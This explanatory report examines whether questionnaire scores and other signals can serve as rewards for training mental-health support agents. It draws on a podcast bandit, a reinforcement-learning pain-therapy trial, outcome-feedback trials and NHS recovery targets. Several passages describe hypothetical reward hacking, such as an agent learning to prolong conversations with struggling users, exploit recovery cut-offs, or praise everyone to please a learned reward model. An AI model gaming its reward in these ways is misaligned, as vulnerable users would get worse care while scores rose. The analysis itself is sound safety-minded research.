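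The program starts with estimates based on the listening histories of older shows, including how well each day's activity predicts the following days. When a new show appears, the program updates its estimate for that show daily and tracks the remaining uncertainty. The more listeners the new show has, the more the estimate depends on that show's own data rather than on the older shows.

The same calculation would work for versions of a support agent. Suppose the versions' true average PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and individual users' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. If a version looks 1 point better than average after $n$ users, its estimated advantage is $n/(n+25)$ points, which is half a point after 25 users and 0.8 points after 100.

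In simulations with real listening data, the program did nearly as well as one that knew each listener's 60-day result immediately. A program that used only whether listeners returned on the second day did poorly and never caught up. In a later experiment on the Spotify app, a simplified version increased long-term listening per recommendation by more than 50% for recently released shows. Across all shows, slightly fewer people tried a new show.

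The method would help a developer of support agents less than these results suggest. Its success came mostly from its starting expectations, and with uninformative ones the program did no better than one that waited 60 days for every result. Spotify could fit the expectations to 8.8 million listening histories, whereas the Ash study has 299 people, many with gaps in their scores. Spotify also records listening automatically, so it doesn't depend on users returning a form.

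A bandit of this kind also chooses among a limited number of options. It could decide sooner which of five versions of Ash to offer new users, but the developer would not learn from it which replies made that version the best.

A program could also learn from past conversations, as SupervisorBot did, but with real questionnaire scores. The Ash data show why this is risky. Users with higher depression scores received more clinical techniques from Ash in the following fortnight, especially encouragement to seek support from other people. This pattern came entirely from differences between users. Ash used more of these techniques with people who were generally more depressed, not with people who had just become worse. A program that learned from the raw correlation would associate encouragement to seek support with depression and could train the agent to stop offering it.

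Statisticians can correct for some of this by giving more weight to old conversations that the new agent would have been more likely to produce. For each reply, they divide the new agent's probability of writing it by the old agent's, then multiply these ratios to get the conversation's weight. If the new agent is 5% more likely to write each of 164 replies, the weight is 1.05¹⁶⁴, or about 3,000. A handful of users would then determine the result, so the method works only for short conversations or for agents that hardly differ.

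### Alliance and use as early signals

The Ash study provides a first test of whether an early questionnaire could replace a later one. Alliance scores at week two explained about 9% of the variance in PHQ-9 scores at week six, nearly the same as the 8% of variance in outcome that alliance explains in human therapy.

This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. If a user's alliance score is 11 points higher, a full standard deviation, their expected PHQ-9 depression score at week six is 0.3 × 6.0 = 1.8 points lower. The forecast for an individual user is still very uncertain, because knowing the alliance score reduces the standard deviation of that PHQ-9 score only from 6.0 to 5.7 points.

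Individual errors would average out in a comparison between two versions of the agent. But a predicted benefit of 1 point on the PHQ-9 would require the new version to raise the average alliance score by about 6 points. That prediction would be right only if alliance caused the whole difference. As in human therapy, part of the link between alliance and PHQ-9 scores may instead come from users who had already begun to improve by week two.

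Time spent with the agent is another convenient signal, because the developer knows it immediately for every user. In the Ash study, its association with improvement differed between groups. In the improving group, each additional standard deviation of use was associated with about half a point more improvement on the PHQ-9 in the same fortnight, and in the small rapidly improving group with 2 points more. Among the non-responders, it was associated with 0.8 points less improvement.

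Heavy use did not necessarily harm the non-responders, since people may use Ash more in a bad fortnight. The researchers also formed the groups partly from the same PHQ-9 scores, which would exaggerate the contrast. But an agent rewarded for use would still have been rewarded for long conversations with the people who were doing worst.

The best early signal may be an early measurement of the outcome itself, which for Ash would be the PHQ-9 score at week two. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that such a measurement is often hard to improve on. The developer would wait two weeks instead of six, but would still get only one score from each user for about 164 messages.

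## A pain-treatment trial in which reinforcement learning used patients' own reports

It is much easier to tell what helped when a program makes only one decision between one score and the next. John Piette of the University of Michigan and his colleagues built such a program for US veterans with chronic back pain and published a randomized trial of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022. Each week, the program decided how much of a therapist's time each patient would get. It did not write or say anything to patients.

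The patients were having cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for pain, which teaches skills such as pacing activity, relaxing and questioning the belief that movement always causes damage. A course usually takes ten weekly sessions, and therapists are scarce. The trial's design paper, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016), cites a survey in which half of the Department of Veterans Affairs' facilities had no psychological services for pain. It also cites evidence that up to a quarter of psychotherapy patients improve after one or two sessions. If a program could identify who still needed a full session, the same therapists could treat more people.

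### Actions, state and reward

The program could choose from three options, which are called actions in reinforcement learning. The researchers subtracted a small penalty from the reward for the two actions that used more of the therapist's time.

| Action | What the patient received that week | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full call | 45 minutes with a therapist by telephone | 0.06 |
| Short call | 15 minutes with a therapist by telephone | 0.02 |
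| Recorded message | An automated call that played the therapist's recorded feedback | 0 |

Under the design paper's plan, a therapist reviewed the patient's week and recorded two to five minutes of comments on it even in the option that took the least therapist time.

The program based each choice on the state, a short numerical description of the patient's situation. An automated system phoned patients every day, and they answered its questions by pressing keys. *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* (Gajane, Newman and colleagues, 2024), a reanalysis of the trial's data, lists eleven items in the state. Seven came from the week's calls: how often the patient had met a walking goal, the change in pain, practice of the CBT skills, the quality and length of sleep, and two ratings of how much pain had interfered with enjoyment of life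 and with general activity. The other four were the session number and, for each of the three actions, a summary of how well it had worked for that patient so far.

The reward used only the steps and the two interference ratings:

$$R = S + I - c$$

$S$ is the change in the patient's step count, scaled to lie between 0 and 0.5. $I$ is the average of the two interference ratings on the same scale, presumably reversed so that less interference gives a higher reward, and $c$ is the penalty for the action. For example, if $S$ is 0.30 and the interference ratings are 6 and 4 out of 10, the ratings average 5 and $I$ is 0.25. The reward is then 0.55 after a recorded message and 0.49 after a full call.

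On this scale, one point of interference changes the reward by 0.05. A full call therefore had to lower interference by 1.2 points more than a recorded message, or raise steps by an equivalent amount, before the program would choose it. The designers built some of the saving in therapist time into the reward, and Gajane and colleagues warn that an extreme cost term could completely determine the program's decisions.

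According to Psychiatric News' *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2022), the daily calls also asked about mood, but mood was not part of the reward. Piette and colleagues originally planned to reward steps alone, because they considered steps an objective measure of physical function and a direct target of the therapy. However, patients read the pedometer and keyed in the number themselves, which made the measure less objective. A study of pain treatment, whose abstract is on the International Association for the Study of Pain's website, found low agreement between patients' improvement in daily steps and in pain intensity. Steps also changed sooner, with half of those who responded on steps doing so by week two and half of those who responded on pain doing so by week four.

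### How the program learned

The learning algorithm, LinUCB, is a bandit like the one that recommended podcasts, except that it also takes the state into account. For each action $a$, it calculates a score and chooses the action with the highest one:

$$p_a = \hat\theta_a^{\top} x + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top} A_a^{-1} x}$$

The patient's state is a list of numbers, $x$. The vector $\hat\theta_a$ contains one weight for each number in $x$, fitted to the rewards that followed earlier uses of action $a$, so the first term is the predicted reward. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A_a$ records the states in which the program has already used the action, and the bonus shrinks as similar cases accumulate. The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the program experiments.

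If the state were always the single number 1, the bonus after $n$ uses of an action would be $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value Gajane and colleagues used in their reanalysis, the bonus would start at 0.3 and fall to 0.1 after eight uses and 0.03 after 99. Suppose the predictions for a patient, after costs, are 0.50 for the recorded message, 0.51 for the short call and 0.49 for the full call, and the bonuses are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. The program chooses the full call because its total, 0.53, is the highest. The full call has the largest bonus because the program has tried it less often with similar patients.

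Eleven items and three actions require only about 33 weights. The program's group had 168 patients for ten weeks each, which provided at most 1,680 decisions for fitting those weights, or roughly 50 per weight.

Learning was still slow by the standards of online services. The design paper predicted that the first patients would get something close to standard care and later ones more personal schedules. Piette and colleagues therefore assigned 1.4 patients to the program for every one in the comparison group. Gajane and colleagues report that patients' outcomes improved on average as the program gained experience. This is consistent with successful learning, but the therapists were also gaining experience.

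The choice of items for the state may also affect who benefits. Gajane and colleagues simulated 50,000 weekly decisions from the trial's data. With all eight items they tested, the average reward was 0.457 for women and 0.446 for men. Without the two interference ratings, women did worse than men (0.416 against 0.434). Both gaps are smaller than the reward penalty for a short call, and only about 21 of the 168 real patients were women. The results are therefore a reason to check for unequal benefits, but not much evidence of harm.

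### The trial's results

The trial enrolled 278 veterans between 2017 and 2020. Their average age was 64, and 89% were men. The comparison group was offered ten 45-minute calls with a therapist. Both groups received the same ten weeks of material and a walking goal 10% above the previous week's average.

The primary outcome was the score on the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, a validated scale that was not used in the reward. Patients mark which of 24 statements about the effects of back pain apply to them, giving a score from 0 to 24, where higher is worse. The trial's plan called for research assistants to collect the answers by telephone at three and six months, after the ten weeks of treatment had ended.

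Piette and colleagues tested whether the program was noninferior to standard therapy, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. The design paper set the margin at 2 points, the smallest change it considered clinically significant. According to the trial's abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, the program's group scored 0.72 points lower than the standard-therapy group at three months (95% confidence interval 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) and 1.24 points lower at six months (2.48 lower to no difference). Both intervals fall well short of a 2-point disadvantage, so the program met the criterion for noninferiority.

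The evidence that the program was better than standard therapy is weaker. At six months, 37% of the program's patients had improved by at least 30% on the disability scale, compared with 19% of those in standard therapy. For pain intensity, the figures were 29% and 17%. Sorting patients by whether they pass a threshold can make a modest difference in averages look large, and the average difference in disability was below 2 points. The groups did not differ significantly on the secondary outcomes.

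The program's patients were more likely to complete all ten weeks (82% versus 57%). Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022) quotes the researchers' estimate that the program needed 30% of the therapist time that ten full calls would take, or about 135 minutes per patient instead of 450. The estimate comes from the mix of session types, so it may leave out the time therapists spent recording messages. The trial's abstract gives a more cautious figure of less than half the therapist time. Before the trial, the team's simulations had predicted that the program would provide 93% of the benefit with 44% of the therapist time.

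### How much the learning contributed

The trial shows that the whole package worked about as well as standard therapy, but not that reinforcement learning was the reason. The package also included daily monitoring, shorter sessions and recorded feedback. To isolate the effect of the learning, the trial would have needed a third group in which the program chose among the same three actions at random or by a fixed rule.

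A later trial in veterans makes this gap more important. It tested a self-directed course of pain CBT in which patients made daily automated reports and a coach sent them recorded feedback every week. According to MIMS's *Self-directed CBT a viable alternative to clinician-delivered CBT for chronic pain*, every patient in that group got the same kind of support. After four months, pain interfered with their lives modestly less than it did for patients treated by clinicians under usual conditions. The difference persisted at six and twelve months, according to ReachMD's *Self-Directed CBT-CP Outperformed Clinician-Delivered CBT in VHA Trial* (2026). Piette's program may therefore have matched standard therapy largely because recorded feedback is good enough for most patients. If so, a rule that always chose the recorded message might have done nearly as well.

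An exercise-app trial, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, included the missing comparison, analysing 7,711 people in four groups: reinforcement learning, random, fixed and control. The learning group averaged 6,282 steps a day in the first month, about 220 more than the random group, and about 150 more than that group in the second month. The random and fixed groups did hardly better than the control group. This is good evidence that learning itself can increase activity, though the gain was about 4% of the usual step count and the trial had many times more participants than Piette's.

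### The same method for opioid misuse

Piette's team next used LinUCB in PowerED, a program for people who had visited an emergency department in pain and reported misusing opioid painkillers. For twelve weeks, the algorithm chose between a brief automated call, a longer automated call and a 20-minute call with a counsellor. The reward came from a weekly risk score based on patients' answers about taking more than prescribed, taking other people's pills, and using the pills for problems such as poor sleep or anxiety.

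Piette, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, followed 228 patients through about 2,400 weekly decisions. The program adapted very slowly. It chose a counsellor 33.5% of the time in its first five weeks, the rate expected from random choice, and 16.4% of the time after 125 weeks. Over roughly the same period, the average risk score predicted for the highest-risk patients fell from 2.3 to 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

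It is also unclear how much the program learned about helping people, because patients already had the best possible risk score in 81% of the weeks with data. The program favoured automated calls whenever it predicted similar results, so the shift away from counsellors may partly reflect that preference. The analysis also evaluated the program using the same self-reports that had trained it, without a comparison group. The trial's registered plan, reproduced in Veeva's *Reducing Non-Medical Opioid Use*, includes a randomized comparison with separate assessments at one, three and six months. Those assessments would serve the same purpose as the disability questionnaire in the pain trial.

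PowerED was not a treatment for depression, but 46% of its patients scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Piette and colleagues suggest that the approach could also help people with mood disorders. Missing reports would make this harder, since PowerED's patients answered only 51% of their daily calls, compared with 88% in the pain trial.

### Using the arrangement with a language model

The daily pain questions are about as crude as a mood proxy, and a patient can answer one in a few seconds. They were safer as a reward in this trial because the program could influence the answers almost solely by changing the treatment. It never talked with patients, and a separate automated call asked the questions. A language model trained on the same reports could also influence the answers through its wording.

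The disability questionnaire would help to expose this. If daily reports improved but disability didn't, the developer would know that the reward had failed. The protection is only partial, because the same patient answers both sets of questions and may try to please the researchers on both. For a support agent, a developer could train on short daily reports and keep the PHQ-9, or preferably an interviewer's rating, for the final test.

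Weekly reports from 168 people could not train a language model to word its replies. Qwen2.5-7B, the small model in RLVER, has about seven billion parameters, compared with 33 weights in the pain trial, and it chooses among a practically unlimited number of replies. The reports might be enough to train a separate bandit that decides what the model works on each week, such as sleep, planning activities or a referral to a human therapist. The model's parameters would then stay fixed, and clinicians could review each option before anyone used it.

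The design paper has two other safeguards that would suit such a system. First, an expert panel could overrule the algorithm, for example with a rule that patients whose activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row should get two full sessions. Second, patients with missing reports were meant to stay in the more intensive forms of treatment, so the program could not save therapist time by losing touch with people.

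A bandit would still undervalue help that works slowly, because it credits each choice with the reward that follows and does not plan for later weeks. If a full call teaches a skill that takes a month to help, the bandit may rate the call no higher than a recorded message. Gajane and colleagues suggest using a Markov decision process, which also models how today's choice changes the patient's future state.

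## Human therapists who are shown, or judged by, the same scores

Therapists can also change what they do in response to a score, and health services have been showing them questionnaire results for more than twenty years. Some clinics give therapists the results as feedback so they can adjust treatment. England's public talking-therapy service also uses the results as a target and publishes the share of patients who recover. Any distortion that appears among therapists should be larger in a trained agent, because therapists have professional standards and other reasons to do good work, while a model in training responds only to its reward.

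### Feedback at every session

The Outcome Rating Scale and the Session Rating Scale belong to a feedback system called the Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS). At each session, the therapist compares the client's total on the Outcome Rating Scale with the progress that similar clients usually make. If the client is behind, the therapist and client discuss what to change.

The system addresses a weakness in therapists' judgment. Research cited in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) found that therapists are poor at telling which clients are not improving and tend to overestimate their own results.

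*The Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS)* (Duncan and Reese, 2015) reviews the early trials, in which researchers randomly assigned clients to therapy with or without the system. Duncan shares the copyright of the system's scales and receives royalties when organisations license them.

| Clients | Number | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| University counselling centre, individual therapy | 74 | 0.54 |
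| University training clinic, individual therapy | 74 | 0.49 |
| Norwegian family counselling centre, couples | 410 | 0.50 |
| University training clinic, couples | 92 | 0.54 |
| US Army substance-abuse clinic, groups | 263 | 0.28 |
| University counselling centre, groups | 84 | 0.41 |

These are large effects for an addition that takes a few minutes per session. *Using Client Feedback to Improve Couple Therapy Outcomes* (Anker, Duncan and Sparks, 2009) reports that in the Norwegian trial, nearly four times as many couples made a clinically significant improvement with feedback as with usual therapy. Couples in the feedback group gained an average of 8.3 points on the 40-point Outcome Rating Scale, compared with 3.1 in usual therapy.

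However, clients in the feedback group had discussed the same scale with their therapist throughout treatment. They may have learned which answers counted as progress, or wanted to show their therapist that they were improving. A few results don't depend on the scale. Fewer of the Norwegian couples in the feedback group had separated or divorced at the six-month follow-up. In the Army trial, commanding officers who didn't know which group a soldier was in gave better ratings to soldiers whose therapists had received feedback.

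### Independent trials

Researchers without a stake in PCOMS have had mixed results. *Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry* (van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues, 2016) tested it on people in Amsterdam who had needed help within 24 hours, many because of suicide risk or psychotic illness. After six weeks, symptoms had improved by 0.31 standard deviations with feedback and 0.56 with usual care, a difference unlikely to be chance. After three months the figures were 0.60 and 0.71, a gap that could easily be chance, and only 129 of the 287 patients in the analysis still had scores. The trial doesn't support using PCOMS with people in crisis, and the six-week result calls for some caution.

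*Enhancing the effect of psychotherapy through systematic client feedback* (Bovendeerd et al., 2021) reports a much larger Dutch trial of 1,733 outpatients with mild to moderate disorders. The main outcome was the OQ-45, a 45-item questionnaire on symptoms, relationships and daily roles that is not part of PCOMS. On its 180-point scale, patients improved by 24.9 points over a year with feedback and 19.6 without it. The difference of 5.3 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of it appeared in the first three months.

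This trial is the best single piece of evidence for the system, but the researchers randomized four treatment centres, not individual patients, so each group consisted of only two centres. At one of the two feedback centres, three of the eight therapists went on long-term sick leave, referrals increased, and only 5% of patients received the feedback as planned, compared with 53% at the other. With so few patients receiving the feedback as planned, it's hard to know how much of the benefit came from it and how much from some other difference between the centres.

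### How much depends on the scale

De Jong's team combined 58 studies of PCOMS and similar systems, with 21,699 patients. Feedback had an average effect size of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, as they did among Ash users after six weeks, this is a benefit of 0.9 points. About 21% of patients dropped out with feedback and 25% without it. The share of patients who got worse did not differ significantly between the two groups.

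The effect was larger on the scales that therapists and clients had been looking at.

| Studies and outcome | Effect size |
|---|---|
| PCOMS studies, Outcome Rating Scale | 0.35 |
| PCOMS studies, other questionnaires | 0.15 |
| All systems, feedback scale used as the outcome | 0.19 |
| All systems, separate outcome scale | 0.08 |

To explain the first pair of figures, De Jong and colleagues suggest that the Outcome Rating Scale may be more sensitive to real change than other questionnaires, or that it may exaggerate the benefit of feedback.

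The Amsterdam trial allows a rough check, because patients in usual care also filled in the Outcome Rating Scale but did not discuss it with anyone. Judging by the published averages, their scores improved over six weeks by 0.67 standard deviations on that scale, 0.69 on a symptom inventory and 0.42 on the OQ-45. The Outcome Rating Scale was about 1.6 times as sensitive as the OQ-45 and about as sensitive as the symptom inventory. A real effect of 0.15 on the OQ-45 would therefore appear as about 0.24 on the Outcome Rating Scale, well below 0.35. The trial was small and many forms were missing, so this result is not conclusive, but it suggests that sensitivity explains only part of the gap.

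Other reviews are less favourable. *Feedback-informed treatment* (Pejtersen, Viinholt and Hansen, 2020) found only six randomized trials of PCOMS that measured well-being with an independent scale. Their pooled effect was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.23, which includes both zero and the 0.15 that de Jong and colleagues found. A 2016 Cochrane review, summarised in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022), pooled 12 studies of PCOMS and the system built around the OQ-45. It found no significant benefit overall and judged the studies to be low quality.

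The most useful result for a developer concerns patients who were not progressing as expected. Feedback had an effect of 0.04 when therapists saw only these patients' raw scores, and 0.12 when they also saw a comparison with expected progress. The effect was 0.36 when therapists were also given tools for finding out what was wrong, such as questions about motivation and the therapeutic alliance. De Jong and colleagues describe an earlier trial that found a benefit only for the half of therapists who used the reports.

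A support agent could use scores in this way without being trained on them. A developer could add a user's latest ratings to the model's prompt, along with the progress that similar users make and questions to ask if the user falls behind. The model's parameters would stay the same, so it could not learn how to raise the ratings.

### Why session ratings crowd near the top

Most clients score at or above the Session Rating Scale's warning line of 36, and scores on longer alliance questionnaires also tend to be high. *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures* (Meier, 2022) cites an earlier review that made 92 estimates from 37 studies and found that scores generally cluster near the top of the range, which researchers call a ceiling effect.

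Meier looked for the pattern among American parolees who had entered a study of drug treatment and had little reason to be grateful. On seven items from the Working Alliance Inventory, 316 of them gave their counsellor an average rating of 27.1 out of 35, which is 1.3 standard deviations below the maximum. Meier counts an average within two standard deviations of the maximum as a ceiling effect. Ash's alliance scores also meet that definition, since its users' average after two weeks was 44.8 out of 60, about 1.4 standard deviations below the maximum.

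Nearly half of the parolees (44%) gave the same answer to all seven items, usually all fours or all fives. Only 17% gave the same answer throughout when they rated their own negative feelings on an eight-item scale, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. Meier thinks many clients may decide early on that they have a good relationship with the helper and then answer every item accordingly. If so, the ratings distinguish clients who have decided this from those who haven't, but reveal little about what happens afterwards.

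Politeness is the more familiar explanation. *Systematic Client Feedback in Youth Mental Health and Addiction Care* cites research in which many clients found it hard to criticise a therapist and sometimes hid their dissatisfaction. Duncan and Reese describe the best test, an experiment in which Reese and colleagues randomly assigned clients to fill in the Session Rating Scale in front of the therapist, in private or anonymously. Ratings were similar in all three conditions.

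Meier cites two studies that found no significant link between people's general wish to make a good impression and alliance ratings. *Social Desirability, Formation of the Therapeutic Alliance, and Dyadic Adjustment* (2012), a thesis on couples therapy, found a link for men but not for women.

The therapist's presence thus seems to matter less than one might expect. But anonymity doesn't remove all politeness, since someone who feels that the therapist tried hard may still rate the session generously. People might be blunter about software, but there is little sign of this in the Ash scores.

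A client can also rate sessions highly while making poor progress. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* describes a man with lifelong depression who was in his fourth course of treatment at the same research programme. He gave almost perfect marks for the depth of every session. His therapist's marks were lower, varied from week to week and did not correlate with his. In an interview at the end, he said he had found the therapy very helpful.

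The ceiling creates a particular problem for reinforcement learning. Suppose five users rate their sessions 40, 40, 40, 40 and 20. If a trainer uses the average, 36, as the baseline $b$, each session rated 40 gets a weight of +4 and the one rated 20 gets −16. The model learns mainly to avoid whatever happened in the low-rated session. It cannot learn which of the other four helped most, because their scores are identical.

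Satisfaction ratings have the same limit. In the large Dutch trial, patients in usual care already rated their treatment 8.6 out of 10. Patients in the feedback group did not give significantly different ratings, although their symptoms improved more. A developer who compared the two treatments by satisfaction alone would have missed the greater improvement.

### The recovery rate of NHS Talking Therapies

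England's National Health Service started its Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in 2008 and renamed it NHS Talking Therapies in 2023. In 2022–23 the programme's therapists saw 1.24 million people and gave more than 664,000 of them a course of treatment, according to *A 'Cultural Models' Approach to Psychotherapy for Refugees and Asylum Seekers*.

Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at nearly every session, so the service usually has a recent score even for someone who stops coming without notice. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England*, which favours the programme, reports that the service had results for 97% of patients who finished a course of treatment (at least two sessions). Earlier psychological services had results for less than 40% and so probably overestimated their success.

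The service sorts these results with three measures. To count towards the recovery rate, a patient must start as a clinical case, with at least 10 points on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7. The patient has recovered if the last scores are below both cut-offs. Reliable improvement ignores the cut-offs. It requires a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7, without an equally large rise on the other scale. Reliable recovery requires both recovery and reliable improvement, as *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies* sets out. (For some anxiety disorders, therapists use a more specific scale in place of the GAD-7.)

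Five invented patients show how the measures differ.

| Patient | PHQ-9, first and last | GAD-7, first and last | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 → 9 | 7 → 7 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 22 → 12 | 7 → 7 | No | Yes | No |
| C | 16 → 9 | 12 → 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 16 → 9 | 12 → 8 | No | Yes | No |
| E | 15 → 9 | 3 → 7 | Yes | No | No |

Patient A's one-point change is smaller than the scale's measurement error, yet it counts as a recovery. Patient B's depression score fell by ten points, from severe to moderate, but this does not count as a recovery. A single point on the anxiety scale separates Patient C from Patient D. Patient E counts as recovered by the first measure, even though their anxiety rose enough to count as a reliable worsening. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* makes the point that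 A and B illustrate, using real cut-offs from the programme. It notes that the designers wanted recovery to mean that a patient's scores were no longer high enough for a family doctor to refer them.

In December 2025, by NHS Digital's figures, 50,951 people finished a course of treatment. The recovery rate leaves out the 2,381 who had not been clinical cases at the start:

$$\frac{23{,}613}{50{,}951 - 2{,}381} \times 100 = 48.6\%$$

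Reliable improvement was 66.5% that month, just below the national target of 67%. In June 2026, according to NHS Digital, the rate was 68.5%, above the target, and 48.1% of patients who had started as clinical cases reliably recovered.

These figures are useful for describing the service, but like Ash's, they have no untreated group for comparison, so they don't measure how much the therapy helps.

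### What a target rewards

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. This can happen to the recovery rate in several ways, even if no one falsifies a form.

The simplest way for a therapist to improve their scores without helping patients more is to choose when to end treatment. Suppose a patient's underlying PHQ-9 score is a steady 11 and each form has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Any single form then has about a 23% chance of showing 9 or less. If the therapist ends treatment the first time this happens, the chance of stopping within four sessions is 1 − 0.77⁴, or about 65%. The patient would then count as recovered without having changed, provided their anxiety score was also low. The true figure would be lower than 65% because each weekly form covers two weeks, so the errors overlap.

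Reliable recovery is much harder to reach by this route. A patient whose first score is 11 would need a last score of 5 or less, and the chance of that happening by luck over four sessions is about 1%. By publishing this stricter measure, the service therefore guards well against one kind of gaming.

Reliable recovery does less to stop services from selecting patients. A patient with depression alone who starts at 10 to 15 on the PHQ-9 needs a fall of 6 points to count as reliably recovered, while one who starts at 22 needs a fall of 13. A service that wanted a higher rate could favour patients with lower starting scores and send the others elsewhere. Reliable improvement reduces this incentive because a fall of 6 points is enough from any starting score, but it makes very mild cases unattractive and gives no extra credit for improvement beyond 6 points.

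A service's recovery rate would also rise if the patients least likely to recover left after one session, because they would not have finished a course and their results would not count. In June 2026, 160,175 referrals ended, and only 58,029 of these (36%) were finished courses. People who received only an assessment or advice account for much of the difference. A support agent's average would rise in the same way if its unhappiest users never returned the second form.

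In 2023, PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reported that therapists accused NHS England of presenting misleading figures to meet its recovery and waiting-time targets. They objected that the data included hundreds of thousands of people who had dropped out without any follow-up. Drop-outs can push the recovery rate either way. Someone who leaves after three sessions, still depressed, counts as a failure, while someone who leaves after one session is left out of the calculation.

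In *Ensuring that the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) programme* (2020), Michael Scott, a psychologist in Liverpool, disputed that the programme had succeeded. He was replying to a review of ten years of its results, which had concluded that recovery rates came close to the 50% found in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy. Scott wrote that better access to therapy was an important aim but did not justify the service in its existing form, on which taxpayers had spent £4 billion.

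The programme's main defence is that its data are nearly complete, which is a strong defence for people who finish a course of treatment. *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, an analysis of the public figures, counted the 2% of patients without a final score as not having improved or recovered. Even if all of them had recovered, the recovery rate would have risen by only about two percentage points.

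The figures also show little sign that trivial changes produce most of the recoveries. NHS Digital notes that reliable recovery always has the lowest rate of the three, but its rate of 48.1% in June 2026 is very close to the plain recovery rate of 48.6% six months earlier. If patients like A made up a large part of the total, the reliable recovery rate would be far lower. The plain recovery rate also hasn't risen much. It was 45% when the *Update* appeared, 49.9% in 2022–23 and 48.6% in December 2025. It would probably have risen steeply if services had learned to manipulate the measure freely, though a steady rate could also hide some selection.

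All of this evidence comes from the questionnaires themselves. Patients hand the forms to the therapist whose service will be judged by the scores, and some may understate their symptoms to end treatment on a good note. Researchers could check whether final PHQ-9 scores include too many nines and too few tens, as they would if therapists were timing discharges around the cut-off. Trained interviewers could also assess a random sample of patients after treatment, without knowing their scores, to see how many of those counted as recovered still had a disorder.

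The cut-offs are a reason not to use recovery as the reward for a support agent. Policy-gradient training would give the agent full credit for moving a user's score from 10 to 9 and none for moving one from 22 to 12. Human services also have an incentive to exploit the cut-offs, but they treat only a few thousand patients at a time, and managers and professional bodies watch them. Training could lead an agent to exploit the cut-offs in the same ways without anyone intending it.

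### Typed therapy sessions linked to outcomes

Services that offer therapy by typed message have full transcripts as well as scores. Ewbank and colleagues used these kinds of records in a 2020 *JAMA Psychiatry* paper to study which parts of CBT are associated with improvement. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* reports that the study covered about 90,000 hours of therapy with 17,000 patients, and discusses it as an alternative to having trained raters watch videotapes.

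Ewbank and colleagues trained a deep-learning model to sort what therapists wrote into categories, such as setting an agenda, reviewing homework or working to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They then examined how the amount of each category related to whether patients' symptoms reliably improved. Patients were more likely to improve when their therapists used more of CBT's methods for change, and less likely to when their sessions contained more talk unrelated to therapy.

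A developer could go a step further and train a reward model, a program that predicts a score for a conversation so that nobody has to wait for the real one. It would learn from past patients to estimate

$$\hat r(h, x) \approx \mathbb{E}[\,x - Y \mid h, x\,]$$

where $x$ is the patient's first PHQ-9 score, $h$ is the text of the sessions and $Y$ is the last PHQ-9 score. The output is the fall in symptoms that usually follows sessions like these in patients who start at that level. A support agent could then receive a reward as soon as a conversation ended.

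This reward would improve on those in RLVER and Preference Tree Optimization in one important respect, because it would come from what real patients reported after treatment rather than from a language model's opinion of a simulated client. Large enough records exist for related tasks. In *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT*, Prasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict clients' outcomes from the symptom reports and usage records of 45,876 people on SilverCloud, an online therapy platform.

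However, predicting recovery is much easier than finding its cause. Suppose there are 100 patients with mild depression, 80 of whom will recover, and 100 with severe depression, 40 of whom will. Praise has no effect on either group, but therapists praise 70 of the mild patients and 30 of the severe ones because the mild patients complete more of their homework.

| | Praised | Not praised |
|---|---|---|
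| Mild patients who recover | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 |
| Severe patients who recover | 12 of 30 | 28 of 70 |
| **All who recover** | **68 of 100** | **52 of 100** |

The recovery rate was 16 percentage points higher among praised patients, although the praise had no effect. A reward model trained on these records would learn to score praise highly, and an agent trained with that model would praise everyone.

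Including the first PHQ-9 score, as the formula does, removes the problem in this example because patients with the same starting score have the same chance of recovery. It doesn't help when patients start to differ during treatment. A patient who feels better in the third week does more homework, and the therapist spends more of the fourth session on it. A patient whose marriage is breaking up may need to talk about that instead. In the records, homework would be correlated with recovery and talk about the marriage with failure, regardless of how much either affected the outcome.

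*A computational approach to measure the linguistic characteristics of psychotherapy* reports that some human therapists consistently get better results than others, but that it is unclear what they do differently. Chen and colleagues also say that researchers know little about how particular therapist behaviours affect patients.

Training an agent against the reward model would make the model's errors worse. Some therapists in the records discussed homework because they had set some and wanted to know how it had gone. An agent could learn to mention homework in every message, since the model scores the words. No therapist in the records wrote that way, so the records would not support the model's prediction for those messages.

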